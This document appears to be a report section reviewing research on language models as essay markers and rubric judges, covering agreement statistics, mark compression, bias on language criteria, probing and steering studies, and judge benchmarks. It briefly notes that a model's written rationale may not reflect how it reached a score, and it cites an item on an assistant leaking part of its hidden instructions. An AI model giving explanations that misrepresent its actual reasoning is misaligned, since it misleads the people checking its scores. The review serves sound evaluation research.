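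Some of this variation comes from how researchers report their results. Some may report only the best figure from dozens of combinations of model and prompt, while others report the average or the full range. Within a single study by Lee and colleagues, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59. Agreement also tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on small sets of classroom work, so a school can't assume it will get the published figures. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average because the studies differed too much in what they measured and reported. The models used most often in those studies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date.

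### Thresholds for approving machine scores

Testing organisations had to decide when a machine was good enough long before language models could mark essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, give the best-known thresholds:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| QWK and correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall from the agreement between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
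| Gap between average machine and human scores | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same gap within any group of test takers | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

At a correlation of 0.70, AI and human scores share about half their variance (0.70² = 0.49). Many of the QWK values Li and colleagues collected fall below 0.70.

A machine that passes these checks ranks similar work much as the human raters do and is about as strict on average. But it may share their biases, so passing doesn't establish that its scores are valid.

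The overall checks can also miss unfairness to a small group. Suppose a machine scores 900 of 1,000 essays without bias but marks the other 100, all by second-language writers, half a standard deviation too low. The average gap across all 1,000 essays is only 0.05 standard deviations, so only the check on separate groups would catch the problem.

What 0.70 means also depends on how well the human raters agree. A machine that measured exactly what two raters have in common would correlate with each of them at the square root of their correlation with each other, according to the formula for unreliable scores in the previous section. If the raters correlate at 0.47, even this ideal machine would reach only 0.69 and fall short of 0.70.

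A machine can much more easily match the level of agreement between human raters. Suppose a perfectly consistent machine's scores correlate at only 0.75 with what the raters' scores have in common. They would still correlate at 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.51 with each rater's scores, which is higher than the correlation between the raters.

### Undergraduate marking at three universities

In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Newer models have since replaced all three. University staff had already marked the assignments out of 100 as part of the students' degrees. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then tested the models on the other 608:

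| University | Assignments tested | QWK, GPT-5.4 | QWK, Claude | QWK, Gemini | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 55–62% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 34–37% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 48–57% |

No model reached 0.70 anywhere, and GPT-5.4 had the best QWK at Cambridge but the worst at the other two universities.

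Each assignment had only one final human mark, so the researchers could not measure how closely human markers agreed with each other. They instead cite a 1997 study of a UK psychology degree, in which first and second markers' scores for compulsory units correlated at 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but below it at Manchester Metropolitan (0.43) and Nottingham (0.46).

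At Nottingham, giving every assignment the average mark would have been about as accurate as using the AI models, as measured by root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses). The constant mark would have had an error of 7.0 marks, compared with 6.7 for Gemini and 7.6 for both Claude and GPT-5.4, even though the models' prompts described how grades were usually distributed. However, the models ranked the assignments better than chance, which a constant mark can't do.

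The models' combined marks differed from the human marks by an average of 8.3 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan had more very high and very low marks, but the researchers calculated that the mix of grades explained only about 0.4 of the 3.1-mark gap. The models were less accurate there even on work in the same grade band. The assignments may have been harder to judge, or the human markers less consistent, but we can't tell without second marks. Manchester Metropolitan also allowed 32 different marks, against 17 at the other two, which makes exact agreement harder.

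The effect of the prompt depended on the model. Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's root-mean-square error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the university's full rubric did not improve any model's accuracy, and it increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks.

Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably beat the best single model, because the models made similar errors. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human marks least. Some of these shared errors may come from the human markers, since one unusually harsh human mark makes all three models look lenient.

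### Compressed marks

The models gave too many marks in the middle of the scale. The size of the error depended on the human mark:

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When human markers scored two assignments ten marks apart, the models scored them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. An error of −11.9 would turn a mark of 75, a First, into a 63.

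Even a perfect machine's marks would show some of this pattern. A high mark is sometimes partly luck, so a second marking will tend to be lower. Random error also spreads human marks out. If their reliability were 0.60, the underlying quality of the work would vary only √0.60 = 77% as much as the marks do. The machine marks had 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Human marking error could therefore explain the mildest compression, but it is unlikely to explain all of the strongest.

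Corsi and colleagues told the models not to bunch their marks, but this improved none of them. They also added 3.9 marks to every mark from Claude to offset its severity, which raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 because it enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between students. A university's choice of correction would therefore depend on which measure it used.

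### Severity on language criteria

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS on almost 40,000 essays. The middle-sized Llama (70B), a 2024 model that has since been replaced, performed best. On 24,728 school essays with a single holistic score from 1 to 6, it reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.60 when the prompt included the full rubric, and its scores averaged 0.05 points below the human scores. With the same prompt, GPT-OSS 120B reached a QWK of 0.30, and its scores averaged 0.68 points below the human scores.

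Agreement was lower on two collections of essays by learners of English, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on several criteria. These essays differ from the holistic ones in their writers, raters and number of levels, so the drop doesn't show that analytic scoring itself is harder for models. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama when the prompt named the criteria without describing their levels:

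| Collection | Criterion | QWK | Average machine score minus human score | Estimated QWK without that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,482 essays | Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| | Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| | Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| | Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| | Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| | Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| 8,487 essays | Language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
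| | Organisation | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| | Content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

The last column is an estimate from the study's rounded figures, using another way of writing QWK:

QWK = 2 × covariance / (human variance + machine variance + gap²)

The gap is the difference between the average machine score and the average human score. Setting it to zero raises the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49, so most of the apparent difference between cohesion and grammar comes from how severely the model scores relative to humans. For content, the gap is small and removing it barely raises the QWK, so the model and the humans mainly disagree about which essays are better.

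The researchers suggest that human raters forgive language errors when the message is clear. The prompt also left out that the writers were learners, so the model may have scored them against the standard of a native speaker.

Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring such gaps on a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for them. They found that five essays were enough to detect that the AI scored grammar more harshly than humans did, but estimating the size of the gap takes more. With five essays, the estimate would be uncertain by more than half a point in either direction, and with 50, by just under 0.2 points.

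The model also gave a narrower range of scores than the humans on every criterion in the table. For content, the standard deviation was 0.70 for the model and 0.99 for the humans.

The study compared the model with a single reference score per essay and has no figures for agreement between humans, so it can't show how close the model came to the best possible agreement. Its evidence on the influence of essay length is also indirect. On essays given a single holistic score, word count correlated at 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with the model's. On essays scored on six criteria, the correlation was higher for the model, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the humans.

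### Partly correct answers

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 20 handwritten answers to an exam question about a stone thrown from a roof. They scored ten answers on six broad skills, each from 0 to 3, and the other ten with a more detailed checklist.

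On the broad skills, the four instructors' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.88, which rose to 0.89 when GPT-4o was added as a fifth rater. On the checklist, adding GPT-4o with no example answer in the prompt lowered the correlation from 0.94 to between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on the randomness setting. The researchers describe the agreement with GPT-4o included as comparable to that among the instructors alone.

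These figures overstate how consistent GPT-4o was with the instructors. They measure the reliability of the raters' average score, which should rise with each good rater added. A fifth instructor as consistent as the other four would have raised the checklist figure from 0.94 to 0.95. Adding GPT-4o instead lowered the implied reliability of a single rater from 0.80 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the instructors. On the first ten answers, it averaged 14.3 out of 18 and they averaged 13.4. It gave full marks to six students, although all four instructors had done so for only one. (The instructors' data include an impossible score of 20 out of 18.)

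Agreement was much worse on answers of middling quality. The intraclass correlation for the broad skills on these answers was 0.28 among the instructors and 0.30 with GPT-4o included. This is weak evidence, because there were only three such answers and the measure falls when answers are similar in quality. The results for the criteria are clearer. The instructors agreed closely about whether a student recognised constant acceleration (0.93) but much less about mathematical procedures (0.41). With GPT-4o included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.51.

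The instructors agreed more when they used the checklist, particularly on middling answers, where agreement was 0.89. But they used it on different answers from those they had scored without it, so the checklist may not be the reason for the improvement.

### Replacing one of several raters

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could replace one human rater without lowering agreement within the group. The researchers used 631 German answers to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had scored each answer, mostly on yes-or-no criteria. The researchers tried 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with many different prompts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for any number of raters.

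For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha. Llama 3.3, another model from 2024, performed best most often.

Baumartz and colleagues call this result an upper bound. They made about 200 replacements per criterion on average, counting each rater they swapped out. Only 14.6% of all replacements left agreement at least as high as before, but with so many attempts, a few successes are likely on almost any criterion. They say schools should validate models against human ratings for each task and criterion.

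A model could also replace a human rater more easily where the human raters disagreed, because the swap can hardly lower agreement much when it is already low. In economics, the human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria, compared with 32 of 72 in medicine. When they judged whether answers to one economics task reached a clear conclusion, alpha was 0.04, barely above chance.

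Replacing two human raters with models succeeded on 93 criteria, slightly more than replacing one. Models tend to agree with each other more than humans do, which raises alpha whether or not their scores are right.

Because the best combination varied, the researchers propose an ensemble that uses different models for different criteria. Corsi and colleagues tried a different method, averaging several models' scores on one piece of work, and found no reliable gain.

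### Repeated runs

Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The intraclass correlation between runs was between 0.968 and 0.999, far above the models' agreement with the human marks. Even so, a student's result sometimes depended on chance. The degree class stayed the same in all five runs for only 87% of assignments with the least stable model and for 99% with the most stable.

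Those models ran at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. Baumartz and colleagues used 0.8 and repeated some of their scoring five times on one economics task. Consistency was high on average, but on some criteria the repeated scores from a few combinations agreed less than chance would predict.

Consistency also depends on the answer being scored. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each of the second ten physics answers four times at each setting. At a temperature of 0.3, it gave one answer 20 out of 20 every time, although the instructors' average score was 17.75. Its scores for another answer, which the instructors scored at 14.5, averaged 13 but had a standard deviation of almost 4. When the researchers added one full-mark example to the prompt, GPT-4o's average score for this answer fell to 3.

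Repeated runs on the same day can't reveal changes to the model. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT gave the same essays different scores at two points in time. A school that checks a model in September may therefore need to check it again after the developer updates it.

### Simple and elaborate scoring methods

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, compared five ways of using a judge model on both student essays and AI outputs. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), they measured the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale. Lower is better. These are the results for GPT-4.1, which has since been replaced, as have the other four models they tested:

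| Method | 235 student essays | 596 responses to harmful requests | 48 biology answers | 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Separate call for each item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
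| Human non-experts | 15.9 | – | 18.7 | – |

The simplest method was best or nearly best on all four benchmarks. On the essays, an error of 13.4% is about two-thirds of a level on the six-level scale. The report's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is relative to weaker judge models using the same simple method, so it doesn't measure that method's advantage over the more elaborate ones.

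The researchers suspect that the optimised prompts were fitted too closely to the artificial answers used for tuning. The result also depends on the model. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better with a separate call for each rubric item (15.5%) than with the whole rubric at once (26.3%).

The comparison with non-experts is preliminary because only three people graded each of the two sets. GPT-4.1's advantage was statistically significant on the essays but not on the biology answers once the researchers allowed for differences between graders. An average error can also hide compression of marks into a narrower range, as the marks from Nottingham show.

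### Differences between groups of writers

These agreement studies provide little direct evidence about fairness to different groups. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' scores varied with the writer's gender, race and first language. The models could infer these characteristics from the writing, and the biases were largest when they inferred correctly.

Their data suggest one way this could happen. Measurable features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, and the university together explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks, compared with 11% in the human marks. Sentence complexity predicted the models' combined marks but not the human ones. These features partly reflect a student's language background and schooling, so a model that rewards them could disadvantage some groups, though the researchers didn't test this. The harsh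 grammar marking that Kucia and colleagues found would also most affect students writing in a second language.

The average gap between machine and human scores is hard to measure for a small group of students. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.70, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.70) = 0.77, in units of the scores' own standard deviation. To estimate a group's average gap to within 0.10, the limit in the 2012 framework, a testing organisation would need about 230 human-scored essays from that group. Few schools have that many from speakers of any one minority language.

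### Why generative scoring needs more evidence

Older scoring engines measure features that experts have chosen, such as grammatical errors and signs of organisation, and a statistical model combines these features to predict human scores. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS, a large US testing organisation, 2024) argues that this design provides validity evidence that a prompted language model lacks. Experts can compare the features with the rubric and check whether any has too much weight. Because the engine learns from human scores, evidence that those scores are valid also supports the engine's scores.

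A language model simply produces a score in response to a prompt. Unless its developers have trained it further on human scores, nothing explicitly links its output to them, and nobody can read the weight of each criterion from its billions of parameters. Casabianca and colleagues therefore call for additional evidence, including:

- reasons for choosing the model, and a record of the prompts and examples;
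- studies of whether scores stay the same over time, and how any variation affects the reliability of reported results;
- expert review of the reasoning the model writes before giving a score;
- a report on the data used to train the model, and on its known biases.

They would still compare the AI's scores with human scores, overall and by group. They also recommend that experts examine answers at every score level, as well as unusual answers, such as those that only copy the question.

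Some of this evidence will be hard to get or interpret. Users often know little about a model's training data. Tang and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence for a score.

Designers could inspect the older scoring engines, but this didn't guarantee valid scores. Some engines rewarded long answers and advanced vocabulary whatever the content. Designers could look up how much weight an engine gave to length, whereas with a language model they have to change the length of an answer and see how the score changes.

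## Whether an AI's score for a criterion depends on that criterion

An AI's scores for a criterion can agree well with human scores even if the AI is judging something else. Suppose human scores for grammar and argument correlate at 0.8 in a set of essays. If a scorer copied the human grammar scores into the argument column, its argument scores would correlate at 0.8 with the human argument scores, above the usual threshold of 0.70 for approving machine scores. But they would not account for the 36% of the variance in the human argument scores that grammar doesn't predict (1 − 0.8²).

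If an AI's argument scores mostly reflect grammar, a school could detect this by comparing them with the human scores for every criterion, because they would match the human grammar scores better than the human argument scores. This check is weaker if the human scores have a halo effect, where a marker's impression of one criterion affects the scores for others. It also can't detect reliance on something that nobody scored, such as length. Experiments give more direct evidence. If researchers change only the quality of an essay's argument, the AI's argument score should change and its grammar score shouldn't.

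### Keywords instead of explanations

An early study of science marking shows how a substitute for the real criterion can go unnoticed. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, a now outdated open model, to write scoring rules for 12 middle-school science questions. They compared these with human-written rules using F1, which is 1 if all the rules match and 0 if none do. F1 averaged 0.664 when the prompt included human rubrics for the other 11 questions, but fell to 0.350 when it also included up to five student answers with human grades.

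Many of the new rules only named keywords. One question asked students to explain how heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. A rule Mixtral wrote for it required students to show the molecules' kinetic energy before and after heating, but not to explain why that energy changes. Students could satisfy such a rule by using the right terms.

Mixtral then scored student answers with each set of rules. Its accuracy was 49.4% with the better rules and 48.4% with the worse ones. Students who use the right terms often understand the physics too, so a rule about vocabulary may give about the same accuracy on ordinary answers as a rule about explanations. Mixtral was a poor marker with either set, since the questions had only two or three score levels and guessing would have been right a third to half of the time.

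The study can't show what produced the scores, because a model can score by different rules from the ones it writes. Wu and colleagues nevertheless treat the written rules as a view of how the model scores. Their matching program also counted some scientifically sound rules as wrong, such as one about a ball cooling when the human rule described heating.

### Looking for criteria inside the models

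Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the models' internal workings instead. They had 25 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, score 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of university students' English. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters. The test's three writing tasks are short answers, emails and essays. Human raters had given each response an overall score, using a rubric with six criteria across the three tasks: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument.

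As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a simple statistical model to predict something from these numbers. If its predictions are accurate on new examples, the activations contain the relevant information, although the language model may not use it.

Huang and colleagues first tried to predict humans' overall scores from each model's activations at the point where it would write its own score. Predictions from the best layer explained an average of 77% of the variance for essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. These figures are somewhat too high because they chose the best of 16 to 42 layers after seeing the results. With a correction for that choice, the predictions beat chance in all 25 models for essays but in only nine for short answers.

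The models' own scores matched the human scores much less closely than these predictions did. Their median correlation with the human scores was 0.41 across the 25 models, and none reached 0.8. Information about quality also tended to decrease towards the last layer, where the predictions typically explained about a third less of the variance than at the best layer.

To isolate each criterion, the researchers had a larger language model rewrite 26 strong responses, weakening one criterion at a time, which produced 104 versions. For each criterion and task, they subtracted the weakened versions' average activations from the originals'. This difference, called a "direction", is the change in the model's activations that accompanies an improvement on that criterion, such as better grammar.

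For emails and essays, the criteria had partly separate directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity was −0.10 between grammar and relevance of the argument, and 0.61 between cohesion and vocabulary. For short answers, grammar and spelling were indistinguishable, with a similarity of 1.00. The rewriting may explain part of that overlap. In one example, the version with weakened spelling also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences, which a model might treat as worse grammar.

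### Steering the score

Separate directions don't show that a model uses the criteria separately, so the researchers also tried steering. They added a direction to a model's activations while it processed the grading prompt and measured the change in its score. Adding the grammar direction should make the model respond as if the grammar were better. When an essay's grammar had been weakened but its vocabulary had not, they checked whether adding the grammar direction raised the score more than adding the vocabulary direction.

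The directions for five of the six criteria raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on scales with a maximum of 5 or 6. The direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. On average, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.7% of the effect. Among the four criteria that affected the score and had reliable measurements, none of the ten possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest, and it raised the scores of responses with weakened vocabulary more than the vocabulary direction did.

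Better measurement made only a modest difference. In the most reliably measured quarter of cases, the advantage was 8.3% of the effect. A comparison within each task found a detectable advantage in 9 of 18 pairs of criteria, but never one above 14% of the effect. Among the seven models whose scores agreed best with the human ones, the advantage was 1.9%, so the result doesn't seem to come only from the worst markers.

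Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may either merge criteria that the test keeps apart or faithfully reproduce a halo effect in human marking. Human scores for each criterion would help to decide between these explanations, but the 75 responses had only overall human scores.

The experiment also allows a third explanation, because the models gave only one overall score. A scorer could judge grammar, vocabulary and cohesion separately and add the results with equal weights. An extra point for vocabulary would then raise the total as much as an extra point for grammar, whichever was weaker in the essay. This scorer would also show no advantage for the matching direction, unless the undamaged criteria were already at the top of their scales.

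The researchers also removed the part shared by all the directions in a task, and what remained no longer raised the score. They conclude that most of the effect came from this shared part. But the imaginary scorer could produce the same result, because adding one point to grammar and then subtracting a third of a point from each of the three criteria leaves the total unchanged. A more direct test would be to ask a model to score each criterion separately and check whether the grammar direction changes the grammar score more than the vocabulary score.

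The results may not apply to the judge models that schools and AI developers use, which are often much larger and have had further training. Each direction also came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. The clearest lesson is that finding a criterion in a model's activations isn't evidence that the model's score depends on it.

### Predicting verdicts without reading the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge model using only its inputs and outputs. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an older model with 7 billion parameters. It decided whether answers by four other small models met the items of HealthBench, the medical checklist benchmark.

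The researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each rubric item, without the answer or the conversation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on items the judge marked as met and on those marked as not met, was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Always predicting the more common verdict would score 50%. The researchers found a similar pattern in a benchmark of research questions. They argue that the wording of a rubric helps predict the verdict independently of the answer, and that this casts doubt on rubric scoring.

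However, a perfect judge's verdicts would also be predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose half of a rubric's items are easy ones that 90% of answers meet, and half are hard ones that 10% meet. A classifier that could tell the easy items from the hard ones would predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 90% balanced accuracy without reading the answers.

The words that helped predict the verdicts fit this explanation. "Fail" and "not" were more common in items that the judge marked as not met. Many HealthBench items describe mistakes, and an answer that avoids the mistake should get a "not met". It would be more worrying if an item's text predicted the judge's errors, but checking this would require correct verdicts for comparison.

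### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in difficulty could explain the predictions, so they ran two further experiments. In the first, they kept the item the same and changed the answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the item and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdicts on 493 such pairs were:

| Answer meant to meet the item | Answer meant to violate it | Share of pairs |
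|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 37.7% |
| Not met | Met | 17.8% |
| Met | Met | 21.7% |
| Not met | Not met | 22.7% |

Only the first row shows the result the researchers intended. A judge that guessed would put about 25% of pairs in each row, so 37.7% is better than chance but not by much. About 60% of the judge's individual verdicts were as intended. Scoring by pairs is always stricter because both verdicts must be right. A judge that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 81% of pairs right.

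Mistral may also have caused some of the errors. It is difficult for a small model to write a medical answer that meets one specific item, or one that violates the item without accidentally meeting it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but they don't report how many answers didn't follow the instructions Mistral was given.

In the second experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of pairs for answers by Google's Gemma and in 32.2% for answers by Meta's Llama. In almost all the remaining pairs, the judge marked both the original criterion and its reversal as not met (82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama).

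An answer can fail to meet both an item and its reversal, though, so two "not met" verdicts can both be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions factor replacement meets neither "Recommends factor replacement" nor "Advises against factor replacement". The verdict has to change only if the reversal is a strict negation, such as "Does not recommend factor replacement". The researchers don't report how many reversals were of this kind, so the low percentages don't show how often the judge was wrong. The judge marked about half of the answers in the first experiment as meeting their item, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

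The first experiment is therefore better evidence that this judge often doesn't respond to what it is supposed to assess. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found a similar weakness in seven judges, though also on a narrow task.

### How accurate stronger judges are

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often judge models reach the right verdict on a single checklist item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, RuVerBench, which contains 2,458 items about work by AI agents. Some items concern research reports, others the full record of an agent's work on a coding task. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), seven times as long as the reports. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, and the researchers then resolved the disagreements.

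*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,486 items about whether a response followed its instructions. It kept only items on which four judge models disagreed when assessing a whole checklist at once. The four models then assessed each item separately, and the items they now agreed on went into the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the judges' explanations, and an item went into the hard set if both reached the same verdict.

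The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, so guessing would score 50. Newer models have since replaced most of these judges.

| Judge | RuVerBench, research reports | RuVerBench, coding records | RubricEval, easy | RubricEval, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | 65.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 84.4 | 56.0 |
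| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.9 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | – | – |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 | – | – |

Qwen2.5 7B, the judge that Bagaria and colleagues used, scored 65.2 even on the easy items. That is close to the 60% rate of correct verdicts in their answer-reversal experiment, so a weak judge could explain much of that result. Qwen3.5 9B is far more accurate on research reports than Llama 3.1 8B despite being only slightly larger, so size alone doesn't explain why some judges are weak.

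The best judges roughly matched the human annotators, but the human figures are averages of two groups, hired annotators and the researchers' internal group. Both groups were also measured against final labels that they had helped to set. On coding records, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, so GPT-5.4 was about five points behind the hired annotators. The researchers also removed subjective and ambiguous criteria before they began, so judges would probably make more mistakes with the rubrics that teachers and developers write.

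Scores on RubricEval's hard set are more difficult to interpret. When people checked 160 items from the two sets, they agreed with 85% of the labels, so even a judge that always agreed with people would score well below 100. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8, but it had helped to choose the labels. Both sets leave out items on which the four judges agreed from the start, so neither gives a typical error rate for rubric scoring.

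High accuracy on separate items is better evidence that a judge's scores depend on the criteria than a high correlation between totals is. The same response meets some items and not others, so a judge that relied only on the response's overall quality would make many mistakes. But the HealthBench experiment showed that item text alone can predict many verdicts, and neither benchmark reports how accurate a classifier would be without seeing the responses. If such a classifier scored 80, a judge's score of 90 would be less impressive than it seems when compared with the 50 expected from guessing.

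### What the judges get wrong

Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of mistake among the strongest judges. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole item, and others added requirements that the item didn't contain. In one simplified example, the item asked whether an assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant had refused to disclose a secret key but had quoted a hidden rule to explain why. The judge marked the item as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was a different criterion from the one in the item.

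The strongest judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, mostly made different mistakes. Compared in pairs, their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. A second model could therefore flag many of the first one's errors. By contrast, the three models that Corsi and colleagues tested on whole undergraduate assignments usually erred in the same direction. Marks out of 100 leave more room for shared tendencies, such as avoiding very high and very low marks, than clear yes-or-no items do.

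Asking the same judge several times is less useful. Taking the majority verdict improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

### Giving each criterion its own place in the score

Test designers can also limit what a model's judgement affects. According to Huang and colleagues, who cite a 2026 report by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai, the developers of the Duolingo English Test divide writing ability into components. A language model may help to measure one component, but its measurement can influence the overall score only through that component. Madnani and colleagues argue that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

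*Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), an earlier case study of the test, gives examples of such measurements. For content, the system compares the words in the response with those in the question and gives rarer words more weight. For coherence, it measures features such as the overlap between sentences. The developers use SHAP to divide each score among the measurements that produced it.

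For a simple weighted sum, this division is easy to calculate. Suppose argument has a weight of 0.4, evidence and language have weights of 0.3 each, and the class averages level 3 on all three. An essay at levels 4, 3 and 2 scores 3.1, compared with a class average of 3.0. Its argument contributes 0.4 × (4 − 3) = +0.4, its evidence contributes nothing, and its language contributes 0.3 × (2 − 3) = −0.3. SHAP extends this idea to scoring models too complex for anyone to read off the weights.

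The design limits how much a bad measurement can affect the total. On a four-level scale, a component with a weight of 0.3 can change it by at most 0.9 points. But the design doesn't guarantee that each component measures what its name suggests. If a language model's score for argument depends on spelling, spelling affects the total through the argument component, and SHAP attributes the effect to argument. Similarly, a response that just repeats the question could score well on a content measure based on shared words.

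Each component therefore needs its own experiment. For example, researchers could add spelling mistakes to essays and check that the measurement of argument stays the same. Like any fixed list of criteria, the design also misses qualities that none of its components measure.

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *AutoSCORE*, use a looser separation. One call to a language model extracts the elements that the rubric asks for, and a second assigns the score. In their example, students say which plastic stretched most in an experiment and suggest improvements to the experiment. A valid conclusion with two improvements earns 3 points. One student proposed stating what kind of plastic each sample was and how much weight was on each clamp. The first call recorded the conclusion but only the suggestion about weight, and the second gave the answer 2 points. Whether naming the plastic counts as an improvement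 is debatable, but a teacher who thought it did could see from the record where the answer lost the point.

The second call also receives the student's full answer so that it can correct errors in the extracted elements. As a result, the quality of the prose can still influence the score directly. Giving the second call only the extracted elements would prevent this, but then it couldn't add anything the first call missed. In tests on 6,656 student responses, the two-step method usually agreed with human scores more closely than a single call did, but this doesn't show that the extracted elements determined the scores.

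### Whether a written rationale explains the score

Judge models often write a rationale for each score, and people tend to find these rationales convincing. In *Can Language Models Evaluate Human Written Text?* (2024), 32 Korean students reviewed a model's scores and comments on their own writing and considered its judgements reasonable 77% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. This is evidence that the feedback was plausible, but it doesn't show that the comments reflected what produced the scores. A judge that responded mainly to polished prose could still write plausible comments about the argument.

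Language models produce text one piece at a time, so a rationale written after a score can't have influenced it. When Peng and colleagues tested AI judges on research reports, they asked for a yes or no first, then a short justification. Many of the judges could reason before answering, but the justification might not match that reasoning. The researchers used the justifications to work out why the judges had made mistakes, so their explanations for the mistakes are less certain than their error rates.

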